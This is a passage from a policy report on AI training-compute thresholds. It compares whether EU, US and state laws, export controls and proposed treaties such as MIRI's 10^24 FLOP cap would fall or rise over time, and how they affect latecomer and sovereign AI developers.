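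The team extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, and could account for a 3,360-fold improvement since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the improvement might have been only 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips over a decade. The team concludes that algorithmic progress has helped developers with plenty of compute more than small ones.

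Most of the latecomers in this report are large by that standard. The invented laboratory's 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP is more than 100 times the compute at which the team estimated the 3,360-fold gain. The finding is worse for a university group with a few chips than for a sovereign AI program. It rests on a long extrapolation, since the team's largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP.

In the same study, a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers. A regulator that set a threshold in 2023 had Transformers in mind, so progress since LSTMs is a poor guide to how fast that threshold has to fall. If new methods improve efficiency mainly in larger training runs, the threshold may fall slowly.

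That pattern may not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up at the time. Developers who are short of chips have more reason to look for methods that work without scaling up.

### A falling threshold and a rising one

Suppose a government has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, efficiency triples each year and the largest training runs grow fourfold. To keep covering models of the same ability, the government has to divide the threshold by three each year. To keep covering only the frontier, it has to multiply the threshold by four. After t years the two policies give

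falling threshold = 10^26 / 3^t

rising threshold = 10^26 × 4^t

After three years the first is about 3.7 × 10^24 and the second 6.4 × 10^27, more than 1,700 times higher.

Now take a developer whose largest run is 10^24 FLOP and whose runs grow fourfold a year. It meets the falling threshold when

10^24 × 4^t = 10^26 / 3^t

which simplifies to 12^t = 100. The answer is t = ln(100) / ln(12) = 4.61 / 2.48, or about 1.9 years, when both the developer's run and the threshold are at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. With a fixed threshold it would have had 3.3 years. With the rising one it would never cross, because it would always be 100 times below.

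The next table repeats the calculation for each efficiency estimate. The estimates measure somewhat different things, so the rows are best read as a range of possibilities.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Estimate from | Falling threshold after three years (FLOP) | Years to meet it from 10^24, growing fourfold a year | Years to meet it from 10^24, not growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han | 2.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 | 10.2 |
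| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

For a fast-growing developer, the choice of estimate changes the date by less than a year and a half, because the developer's own growth closes much of the gap. The choice matters far more for a developer with a flat compute budget, which could have ten years or less than two, depending on the estimate.

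At the higher rates, the policy soon stops making sense. If the threshold fell tenfold a year, in three years it would reach 10^23 FLOP, where the EU's lighter duties already begin. Ho's 80% range of 2- to 50-fold a year would put the threshold anywhere from about 10^25 to below 10^21 FLOP after three years, so a regulator could not sensibly fix a schedule in advance.

Lowering the European threshold would affect latecomers sooner. If it fell threefold a year from 10^25, it would reach 3.7 × 10^23 in three years. Of the nine state-backed models compared in the previous section, only BharatGen's Param2 would be below it.

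### Wider access and better performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why efficiency can support either policy. They count both better algorithms and cheaper chips as efficiency gains, and distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money.

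In one hypothetical case, a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual all want to build a model with some new ability. As efficiency improves, the large developer builds it first, the company second and the individual last. By then the large developer has moved on to abilities that the others can't reach.

The same pattern appears with the numbers used above. A developer whose largest training run used 10^24 FLOP is 500 times behind the largest known run. If its compute grows fourfold a year and its efficiency threefold, it will match that run's effective compute in about two and a half years. If the leaders improve at the same rates, they will still be 500 times ahead by then.

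Because of the access effect, a regulator guarding against one known ability has to lower the threshold, but one watching for new abilities can let it rise because of the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues lean towards monitoring the largest developers, which they think would address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want these developers to test for dangerous abilities and warn governments, which could then build defences before those abilities spread. To defend against biological weapons, for example, a government could screen orders for synthetic DNA and control laboratory equipment. A latecomer would be better off under this approach than under a falling threshold, because the safeguards target people who want to cause harm rather than everyone who trains a model.

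Proponents of this approach acknowledge two weak points. Some abilities may favour attackers so heavily that no defence works, and governments may then have to stop those abilities from spreading. Extra compute may also stop making models more useful at some task. The leaders would then lose their advantage at that task, and a rising threshold would exempt developers whose models were just as dangerous as the leaders'.

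A falling threshold can also catch latecomers too early. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but published almost none of this information for GPT-4. If a regulator lowers the threshold as fast as the best laboratories improve their algorithms, a latecomer using older methods could cross it with a model that lacks the ability the regulator fears.

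Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. If society gets better at defending itself, or regulators learn that models of a certain size are harmless, the threshold can fall more slowly or rise. They add that falling costs bring more start-ups and academics above any given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Under the AI Act, the Commission must consider both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" when it amends the threshold. Heim and Koessler object that more efficient hardware makes a run of 10^25 FLOP cheaper without making the model any more dangerous.

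### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the best-known strong model below the European threshold in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold of 10^25 and about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold used elsewhere. EU negotiators had agreed on their threshold a year before the model's release. If they had also agreed to divide it by three each year, by then it would have almost exactly matched the model's training compute.

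A later version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives its score on Artificial Analysis's index as 65.9, compared with 21.5 for GPT-4, the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP. The index exaggerates the difference in capability because it includes recent kinds of task that nobody trained GPT-4 to do. Even so, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is much more capable, but only GPT-4 exceeds the compute threshold above which European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

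DeepSeek's success supports the premise of the ratchet, but lowering the threshold would be a clumsy response. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cover DeepSeek-V3, but also Switzerland's Apertus and the Emirati Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that used more compute than DeepSeek-V3. In the EU, the Commission can instead designate a model for its capabilities, whatever its training compute, which would cover DeepSeek without affecting the Swiss universities that built Apertus.

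### When training compute stops tracking risk

A regulator can correct for steady efficiency gains by lowering the threshold. Other developments weaken the link between training compute and risk so much that perhaps no threshold would work well. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to get frontier abilities from a model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model after training, or giving it more compute when it is used.

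#### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, can save a lot of compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Distillation helps latecomers catch up more than it helps leaders get ahead, because somebody has to train the teacher first. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Fenwick doubts that a developer could escape duties under the EU AI Act by training a student model below 10^25 FLOP, because the Act also allows classification by benchmarks and other indicators.

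#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning after pre-training changes what a given amount of compute can achieve. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it put more work into the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. This weakens the claim in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* that frontier language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so GPT-5 may have been an exception.

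Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that improvements made after pre-training would not let a model skip several generations of scaling. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are a fair test of this claim. Ho and a colleague estimated that these models gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have brought. This is within the 5- to 20-fold range that Heim and Koessler had cited. Heim and Koessler suggest that a regulator could allow for such gains by setting the threshold about ten times lower from the start. A 10^26 threshold would then be lowered once, to the European level of 10^25, which is still above the training compute of most sovereign models.

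#### Computation during use

Inference is the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. By that rule, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained on about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. No current threshold would cover the first model. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing threshold law imposes duties based on inference.

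Ord also notes that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of inference, and that the benefit is greatest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model needs the extra computation every time it runs, which would be hard for a laboratory with few chips, though the cost is falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms for running models improve about threefold a year.

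A regulator could try to count inference, but the total would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer might not know. Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 FLOP for most models and adding a much lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to make good use of heavy inference. The lower threshold would immediately affect latecomers. The hypothetical laboratory's model, at 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed it if the laboratory trained the model for heavy inference. Ord concedes that this rule would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

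#### Whether to give up the threshold

Hooker and Caputo conclude more broadly that regulators should rely much less on compute. When Hooker wrote in 2024, no model in use had reached the US threshold of 10^26. Hooker argued that the threshold therefore rested on a belief that more compute would bring unforeseen risks, but that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler reply that this uncertainty is the reason to use compute as a first filter that triggers tests.

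That reply works better for models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it, which nobody would be required to test. Caputo is mainly concerned with the dangerous models below it, and doubts that the Commission's staff can examine the capabilities of every general-purpose model. In practice they will rely on the 10^25 FLOP threshold and on knowing who the few leading companies are. Both shortcuts will fail if reasoning methods allow many more companies to build frontier models. The Commission has since answered part of this criticism by counting the compute used to generate private training data, but it still doesn't count inference by customers.

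Lowering the threshold would not solve Caputo's problem for long. Barnett, who wants thresholds to fall, accepts that regulating by compute would become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. At the efficiency the Swiss team achieved, one data-centre chip performs about 10^22 FLOP in a year. If a 10^26 threshold fell threefold a year, it would reach that level in a little over eight years. If it fell tenfold a year, it would take four.

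Caputo wants regulators to require more transparency and to monitor data, inference compute and new algorithms. Under such a system, a latecomer could attract scrutiny for finding an efficient way to train good models, even if its training runs stayed far below 10^25 FLOP.

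## Which way governments have moved their thresholds

So far no government has lowered the training-compute threshold in an AI safety law. Since the first such threshold took effect in October 2023, governments have abolished one, raised a minor one before it applied, changed the tests that accompany another and left the rest unchanged. The idea that thresholds will ratchet downward is therefore still a prediction. American export controls have a much longer history, and their thresholds have moved both up and down, so they are a better guide to what might lead governments to lower one.

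| Date | Rule | Change | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | US definition of a supercomputer for export control | 195 to 1,500 MTOPS | Up | Ordinary computers had become faster |
| 1999–2002 | US limit on computers for military buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia | 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, in five steps | Up | Computers of this speed were widely available |
| November 2023 | US chip export rules | One condition dropped and a second, lower performance limit added | Down | Closing loopholes |
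| January 2025 | Biden's executive order on AI | 10^26 reporting threshold revoked | Abolished | Removing barriers to American AI innovation |
| July 2025 | EU guidelines on which models count as general-purpose | 10^22 FLOP in the draft, 10^23 in the final text | Up | 10^23 is typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a lot of data |
| March 2026 | New York's RAISE Act | $100 million cost test replaced by a $500 million revenue test; 10^26 kept | Mixed | Matching California's law |
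| November 2026 | US export control on model weights | 10^26 threshold rescinded | Abolished | Burden on US companies and harm to relations with allies (given in May 2025) |

MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) measures a computer's speed. The table omits the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk and the 10^26 FLOP thresholds in California and South Korea because nobody has changed them.

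### The European Commission's power to amend

The Commission can change the European threshold without a new law. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the Act's text as amended in July 2026, requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for example if algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission would use a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. They can extend this period to six months.

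Article 51 doesn't fit the ratchet argument well, because the AI Act compares a model with the most advanced models of the day. Better algorithms would justify a lower threshold if they let developers reach the frontier with less than 10^25 FLOP, but not if they only let developers reproduce GPT-4 with less. In a Q&A on the Act, the European Commission says any update would aim to keep singling out the most advanced models, and that it could add further thresholds as well as adjust the existing one.

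#### The Joint Research Centre studies

In October 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. The study on compute, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), recommends raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the current one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Heim, of Heim and Koessler, co-wrote the study. Its recommendation does not bind the Commission.

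Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Like Heim and Koessler, they consider better algorithms a reason to lower it and stronger defences in society a reason to raise it. The regulator's limited staff is another reason to raise it, because each assessment takes time and expertise.

One proposal would have the regulator review the threshold twice a year. At the frontier's current pace, a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for about a twofold increase in training compute. Developers would also get published projections of future thresholds, so that a change didn't surprise them halfway through a training run.

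Erben and colleagues treat lowering the threshold as a last resort and prefer other regulatory tools for abilities that spread to smaller models. A cut big enough to cover efficient new models would also cover many old ones, and the regulator might have to exempt models by development date.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have helped latecomers immediately. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI listed above 10^25 in mid-2025, only two would have stayed above the threshold. The models from Mistral and Aramco would have fallen below it, but so would every listed model from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

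The relief might not last, because on Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will exceed the study's 10 to 20 by the end of 2026. But raising the threshold automatically could set it too high. Had the European threshold risen fourfold a year from December 2023, it would now be 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, higher than the largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026, and the European rules might not have presumed systemic risk for any publicly known model.

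A companion study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying the most capable models directly, by combining scores from a varied set of benchmarks into a simpler measure of overall capability. This measure could help the Commission designate efficient models like DeepSeek-V3. Using little compute would then no longer help a latecomer avoid designation if its model did well on the benchmarks.

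#### What the Commission has done

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that, even before the rules applied, France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who helped lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, also supported revising it. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

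In early 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for carrying out the Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among them, although the first item was the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that the Commission put off some items, including the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. As an earlier section noted, the Commission had still not committed to an update in April.

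The Commission does not appear to have amended the threshold since. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July, left it at 10^25. The account of the national governments' AI Board meeting on 18 November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covers industrial policy, AI literacy and the Board's own rules but does not mention a change to the threshold. Even an amendment adopted in December would not normally take effect before March 2027.

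The Commission has raised only one compute threshold, the one for its lighter duties. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the draft guidelines would have treated models as general-purpose from about 10^22 FLOP, while the final version uses 10^23. The change spares small developers and university groups, but none of the nine sovereign models compared earlier, since all of them are probably above 10^23.

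### Review clauses in California and New York

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that "frontier model" still means a model at the frontier of AI development and "large frontier developer" still means a well-resourced one. The department must consider thresholds used elsewhere, how early a developer could tell that the law covers it, and whether an outsider could verify that.

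This mandate favours raising the threshold as training runs grow. But if the legislature doesn't pass a bill, the threshold stays at 10^26.

New York's act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report each year on its work. Once the act takes effect, those reports could lead to proposals for changes. The only revision so far replaced a cost test with a revenue test, which had mixed effects on latecomers. A company that passed 10^26 operations at low cost lost its complete exemption but may still avoid the heavier duties.

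The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the computing cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, $5 million would buy about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the European threshold. Even so, few latecomers would have had duties under the act, because it applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

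The 2026 amendments removed that spending test. If the distillation clause survived them, it would matter more to latecomers, because a laboratory's distilled model could count as a frontier model even if it was trained with a small fraction of 10^26 operations. The revenue test would still exempt the laboratory from the heavier duties. Under California's compute test, which New York has adopted, a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

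### How export limits have moved

#### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

During the Cold War the United States restricted exports of powerful computers, which could help a rival design nuclear weapons or break codes. Computers improved so quickly that any fixed limit soon covered ordinary machines. The Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 1994.

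From 1996, exports to a middle group of countries, including China, India and Russia, needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military and above 7,000 if it was civilian. The limit for military buyers stayed at 2,000 for more than three years. Presidents Clinton and Bush then announced five increases:

- 6,500 in July 1999
- 12,500 in February 2000
- 28,000 in August 2000
- 85,000 in January 2001
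- 190,000 in January 2002

The limit rose 95-fold in six years, or about 2.1-fold a year, but nearly all of the increase came in the last two and a half years. In the meantime, it had covered products not generally considered supercomputers. Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer released in 1999, as powerful enough to fall under the export rules.

Security fears delayed the increases. After reports that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained American computers, Congress in 1997 required exporters to notify the government before shipping machines above 2,000 MTOPS to the middle group. The president could raise that level only after giving Congress 180 days' notice. The limit eventually went up because American manufacturers were losing sales and officials could not track machines that shops sold by the thousand.

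This history is only partly encouraging for latecomers. An export limit stops working once buyers can get the same product elsewhere, so a government gains little by keeping it. A safety threshold may still be useful when many developers can cross it, because their models can be dangerous even if similar ones already exist. It does become harder to administer as more developers cross it.

#### The chip rules of 2023

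The United States moved its chip controls in the opposite direction. The first version, from October 2022, restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. The measure of performance, now called total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800.

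Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing performance as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly. The rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could sell the A800 in China without a licence. In 2023 the US government dropped the data-exchange limit and added a second performance limit of 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area. The original performance limit of 4,800 did not change, but the rule now covered many more chips.

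According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the government also required notice of exports of some chips just below the restricted level and exempted certain chips for consumer products. It extended the licensing requirement to all countries under a US arms embargo and to companies headquartered in them, wherever the chips were going. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement for companies headquartered in those countries still applies.

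Evasion of this kind could affect safety thresholds too. If developers kept their training runs just below 10^25 FLOP and did the rest of the work in ways that didn't count, a regulator could widen the definition of training compute, which can have the same effect as lowering the threshold. Suppose a latecomer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and 3 × 10^24 to generate private training data. The training run alone is below the European threshold, but the Commission's guidelines count both, and the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above it.

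#### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the clearest example of a training-compute threshold in export law. Under classification ECCN 4E091, exporters would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights, or trained parameters, of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights.

The rule also had a provision that could raise the effective threshold. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, whatever its training compute, because a foreign buyer could download the better model instead. If an open-weight developer had caught up with the leaders, the rule would have controlled few closed models. The same reasoning had earlier led to higher supercomputer limits, but this rule included it from the start.

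The threshold could have affected latecomers who trained their own models as well as those who wanted American ones. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* lists, among its warning signs for exporters, a cloud company helping to train a model covered by 4E091 for certain foreign-headquartered customers. A laboratory outside the group of close US allies might therefore have had trouble renting American computing power for a run above 10^26, although none of the sovereign programs compared earlier was close to needing a run that large.

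None of this was tested, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule that formally abolished 4E091 on 19 November 2026. The same rule tightened licensing of chips and data centres, although BIS had eased its review of some chip exports to China in January. The United States has given up the only export control that depended on training compute, but its controls on hardware have grown overall.

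### What decides the direction

Administrative workload gives the EU a reason to raise its threshold. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026, about two per staff member. A threshold of 10^26 would reduce the number of models to 24.

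A regulator can also save work by choosing which companies to pursue. Uuk reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including which ones affected the EU and how the companies had changed their precautions. If the Commission concentrates on the leaders, a latecomer above 10^25 FLOP may hear little from it, but still has to comply and can't be sure of being left alone.

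Industry has also pressed for higher thresholds, both in Europe and in the 1990s. This pressure helps latecomers most when their own government has a say in the decision. France and Germany can press the Commission on behalf of European developers, but Saudi Arabia, India and Switzerland have no vote in the EU and would benefit from a higher European threshold only because it would apply to everyone.

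No government has yet lowered a safety threshold because of security fears, even after the incidents of 2026. In November, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about models with dangerous hacking abilities. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they asked for full enforcement and the means to verify companies' compute reports, but not for a lower threshold. The models that worried them came from the largest developers, which the existing threshold already covers. An attack using a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is below that threshold, would create much stronger pressure to lower it.

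Export and safety thresholds have moved differently partly because governments are responding to different failures. When a chip maker designs a product to fall below an export limit, the government can see the loophole in the company's catalogue and has a rival country in mind. A safety regulator seldom has such clear evidence that a smaller model is dangerous. BIS can also change its rules quickly. In November 2026, it published new controls that took effect the same day and invited comments afterwards. California needs a new law to move its threshold, and the Commission has to wait for possible objections.

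Slow procedures protect latecomers from a sudden cut in the threshold, but they also delay the increases that would keep it at the frontier. So far, latecomers have had more reason to worry about growing into a fixed threshold than about a government lowering it, but the evidence covers little time. By early December 2026, the EU's systemic-risk duties had applied for sixteen months, California's law for eleven and South Korea's for a little over ten, mostly without inspections or fines. The first scheduled review, in California, is due by 1 January 2027.

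## Proposed treaties with limits below the frontier

At least two proposed treaties would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the one in California, New York and South Korea. A ban at that level would have prohibited training at least five of the nine state-backed models compared earlier, including Switzerland's Apertus. No government has adopted either proposal, and no international agreement in force limits training compute.

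Proponents of these treaties want to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) because they think it could cause human extinction. If any developer anywhere could cause extinction this way, a treaty can't prevent it while exempting latecomers.

### The limits

MIRI published the most detailed draft in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose three limits:

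- No training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. This covers any training of a model that predates the agreement.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. It may use only methods on an approved list.

An international technical body could exempt projects above the cap that it considered safe, such as medical or self-driving systems. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

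These amounts are small compared with those in the threshold laws. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.6 million and a run of 10^22 about $16,000, at the Swiss team's efficiency and Heim and Koessler's rental price. Many university groups could afford a run that needed the two inspectors' approval.

Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI had proposed the same cap two years earlier. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that only an international laboratory called MAGIC could train models above 10^24 FLOP. A companion draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), adds a "danger threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, above which developers would have to show that they followed safety rules. It would also ban the possession and use of models above 10^24 FLOP, which MIRI's draft would not.

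In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests a much higher cap. His example is 10^27 FLOP for training (about twice the largest known run) and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model (roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100s). None of the sovereign programs compared earlier comes close to either limit.

Aguirre's rules for counting compute are stricter than the EU's, though. They add the teacher's training compute to a distilled model's total, and the original model's training compute to a fine-tuned model's total. If the EU counted this way, a small model distilled from a teacher trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would cross the EU's threshold.

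A fourth proposal, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, is aimed at countries that are behind. Middle powers would form a coalition to deter anyone, superpowers included, from building superintelligence. According to the paper, a middle power that sides with a superpower instead has to hope the superpower will still respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage from AI, and has little say over whether the superpower avoids a catastrophe. The coalition would complement verification rules such as Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft, which include the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. A country that accepted those rules would give up larger national models in the hope of stopping the superpowers as well.

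### Which national projects would stop

The table applies MIRI's limits to the training compute estimated earlier for sovereign models, as if developers had started those projects after the agreement took effect.

| Project | Training compute (FLOP) | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Aramco's model, Apertus 70B, Falcon 180B, K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2 | 1.7 × 10^24 to about 10^25 | Banned |
| Motif 3 beta | 0.8–1.6 × 10^24 | Too close to the cap to tell |
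| Solar Open 2 | 9.0 × 10^23 | Probably banned, because it builds on an older model |
| Sarvam 105B, Param2 | 1.4–7.2 × 10^23 | Allowed with American and Chinese approval |
| Fine-tuning a 24-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10^22 | Allowed with American and Chinese approval |
| Fine-tuning the same model on 10 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10^21 | Allowed without approval |

The draft would also stop the larger models that LG and Sarvam are planning, if those models use as much compute as estimated earlier. Latecomers could only train small models from scratch or make modest adaptations to existing ones. Under Miotti's treaty, even the smallest project in the table would exceed the danger threshold.

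Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because they expected models trained with that much compute and 2025 methods to be safe, and they wanted a margin in case methods improved. They don't claim that every model they would ban is dangerous. They count 50 to 100 models that had already passed the limit by mid-2025.

### Who could change the limits

Under MIRI's draft, an Executive Council consisting at first of the United States and China would control the limits. The technical body would propose changes, and either country could veto them. In an emergency, the body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The draft sets no direction for threshold changes, but the director could use this emergency power only when waiting would pose a security risk, so the power would mostly serve to lower thresholds.

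Other countries could recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore, and could attend a review conference every three years. The Council might later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. These criteria could favour a country that makes chips or chip-making machines over one that has only trained a national model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two superpowers.

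Miotti's treaty would give latecomers more say. All member countries would review the thresholds at least once a year, and an international agency would adjust them, though members would still have to negotiate that agency. But according to the treaty's summary, the thresholds "will need to be lowered over time" as algorithms improve. Critics of threshold laws predict this downward ratchet. If the cap fell by a factor of three each year, it would be below the training compute of all nine sovereign models within two years. The agency could lift the ban only if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

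MIRI's draft would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, so it relies less on lowering the cap. Barnett also expects such a ban to be necessary.

### Joining late, staying out and leaving

Both plans would let countries join later, but neither would give a late joiner a higher cap or extra time to catch up. In MIRI's draft, the main reward for joining is access to chips. Sales between members would normally be approved, and sales to outsiders normally refused. By joining, some latecomers might find chips easier to buy than they do under today's American export licences. Chip-making equipment would be harder to get, because the United States and China would both have to approve each sale. Miotti's plan would similarly use export controls against countries that stayed out and offer members technical expertise.

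A country could not avoid the limits by refusing to sign. MIRI's draft authorises members to act against anyone who appears to be developing superintelligence, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes. It would also create a presumption that unauthorised training above the cap was aimed at superintelligence. On a strict reading, members could therefore take these measures against a non-member that trained a model like Apertus, although they would have to show that any action was necessary and proportionate.

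A country could leave the treaty only after giving a year's notice and handing over or disabling its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster above the 16-chip limit. A latecomer that had spent ten years building data centres as a member would lose them by withdrawing.

Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China led the coalition, nearly all other countries would join. They model much of their draft on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. But they acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside that treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. India now has a sovereign AI program and politicians who want more independence from American technology, so it might again be hard to persuade.

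### Is an equal cap fair to latecomers?

One argument for an equal cap is that the leaders would give up the most. The largest known training run used 500 times as much compute as the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, while the hypothetical laboratory, at 1.8 × 10^24, would have to cut its next run by about 44%. Scher and colleagues list giving up America's technological lead among the disadvantages of their plan. Latecomers would also share the main benefit, because a catastrophe caused by an American or Chinese model would harm Switzerland and India too.

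A latecomer can reply that a freeze preserves what the leaders already have. Under MIRI's draft, OpenAI could keep running the versions of ChatGPT that existed when the agreement began, however much compute it had used to train them. A laboratory in Seoul could not train an equivalent, and the ban on efficiency research would stop it from finding a way to do so with less compute. Other members would need the owners' permission to use the leaders' models.

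Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below current levels. That treaty made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, but MIRI's draft would let AI companies keep their largest models. Miotti's treaty is closer to the naval precedent because it would ban the use of existing models above the cap. The ban would also require Switzerland to give up Apertus, and would be hard to enforce against open-weight models because people everywhere already have copies.

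Those copies also weaken the latecomers' objection to MIRI's draft. A country could keep using the best open-weight models released before the agreement and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. It would still be behind the leaders, but it wouldn't have to rely only on models it had trained itself.

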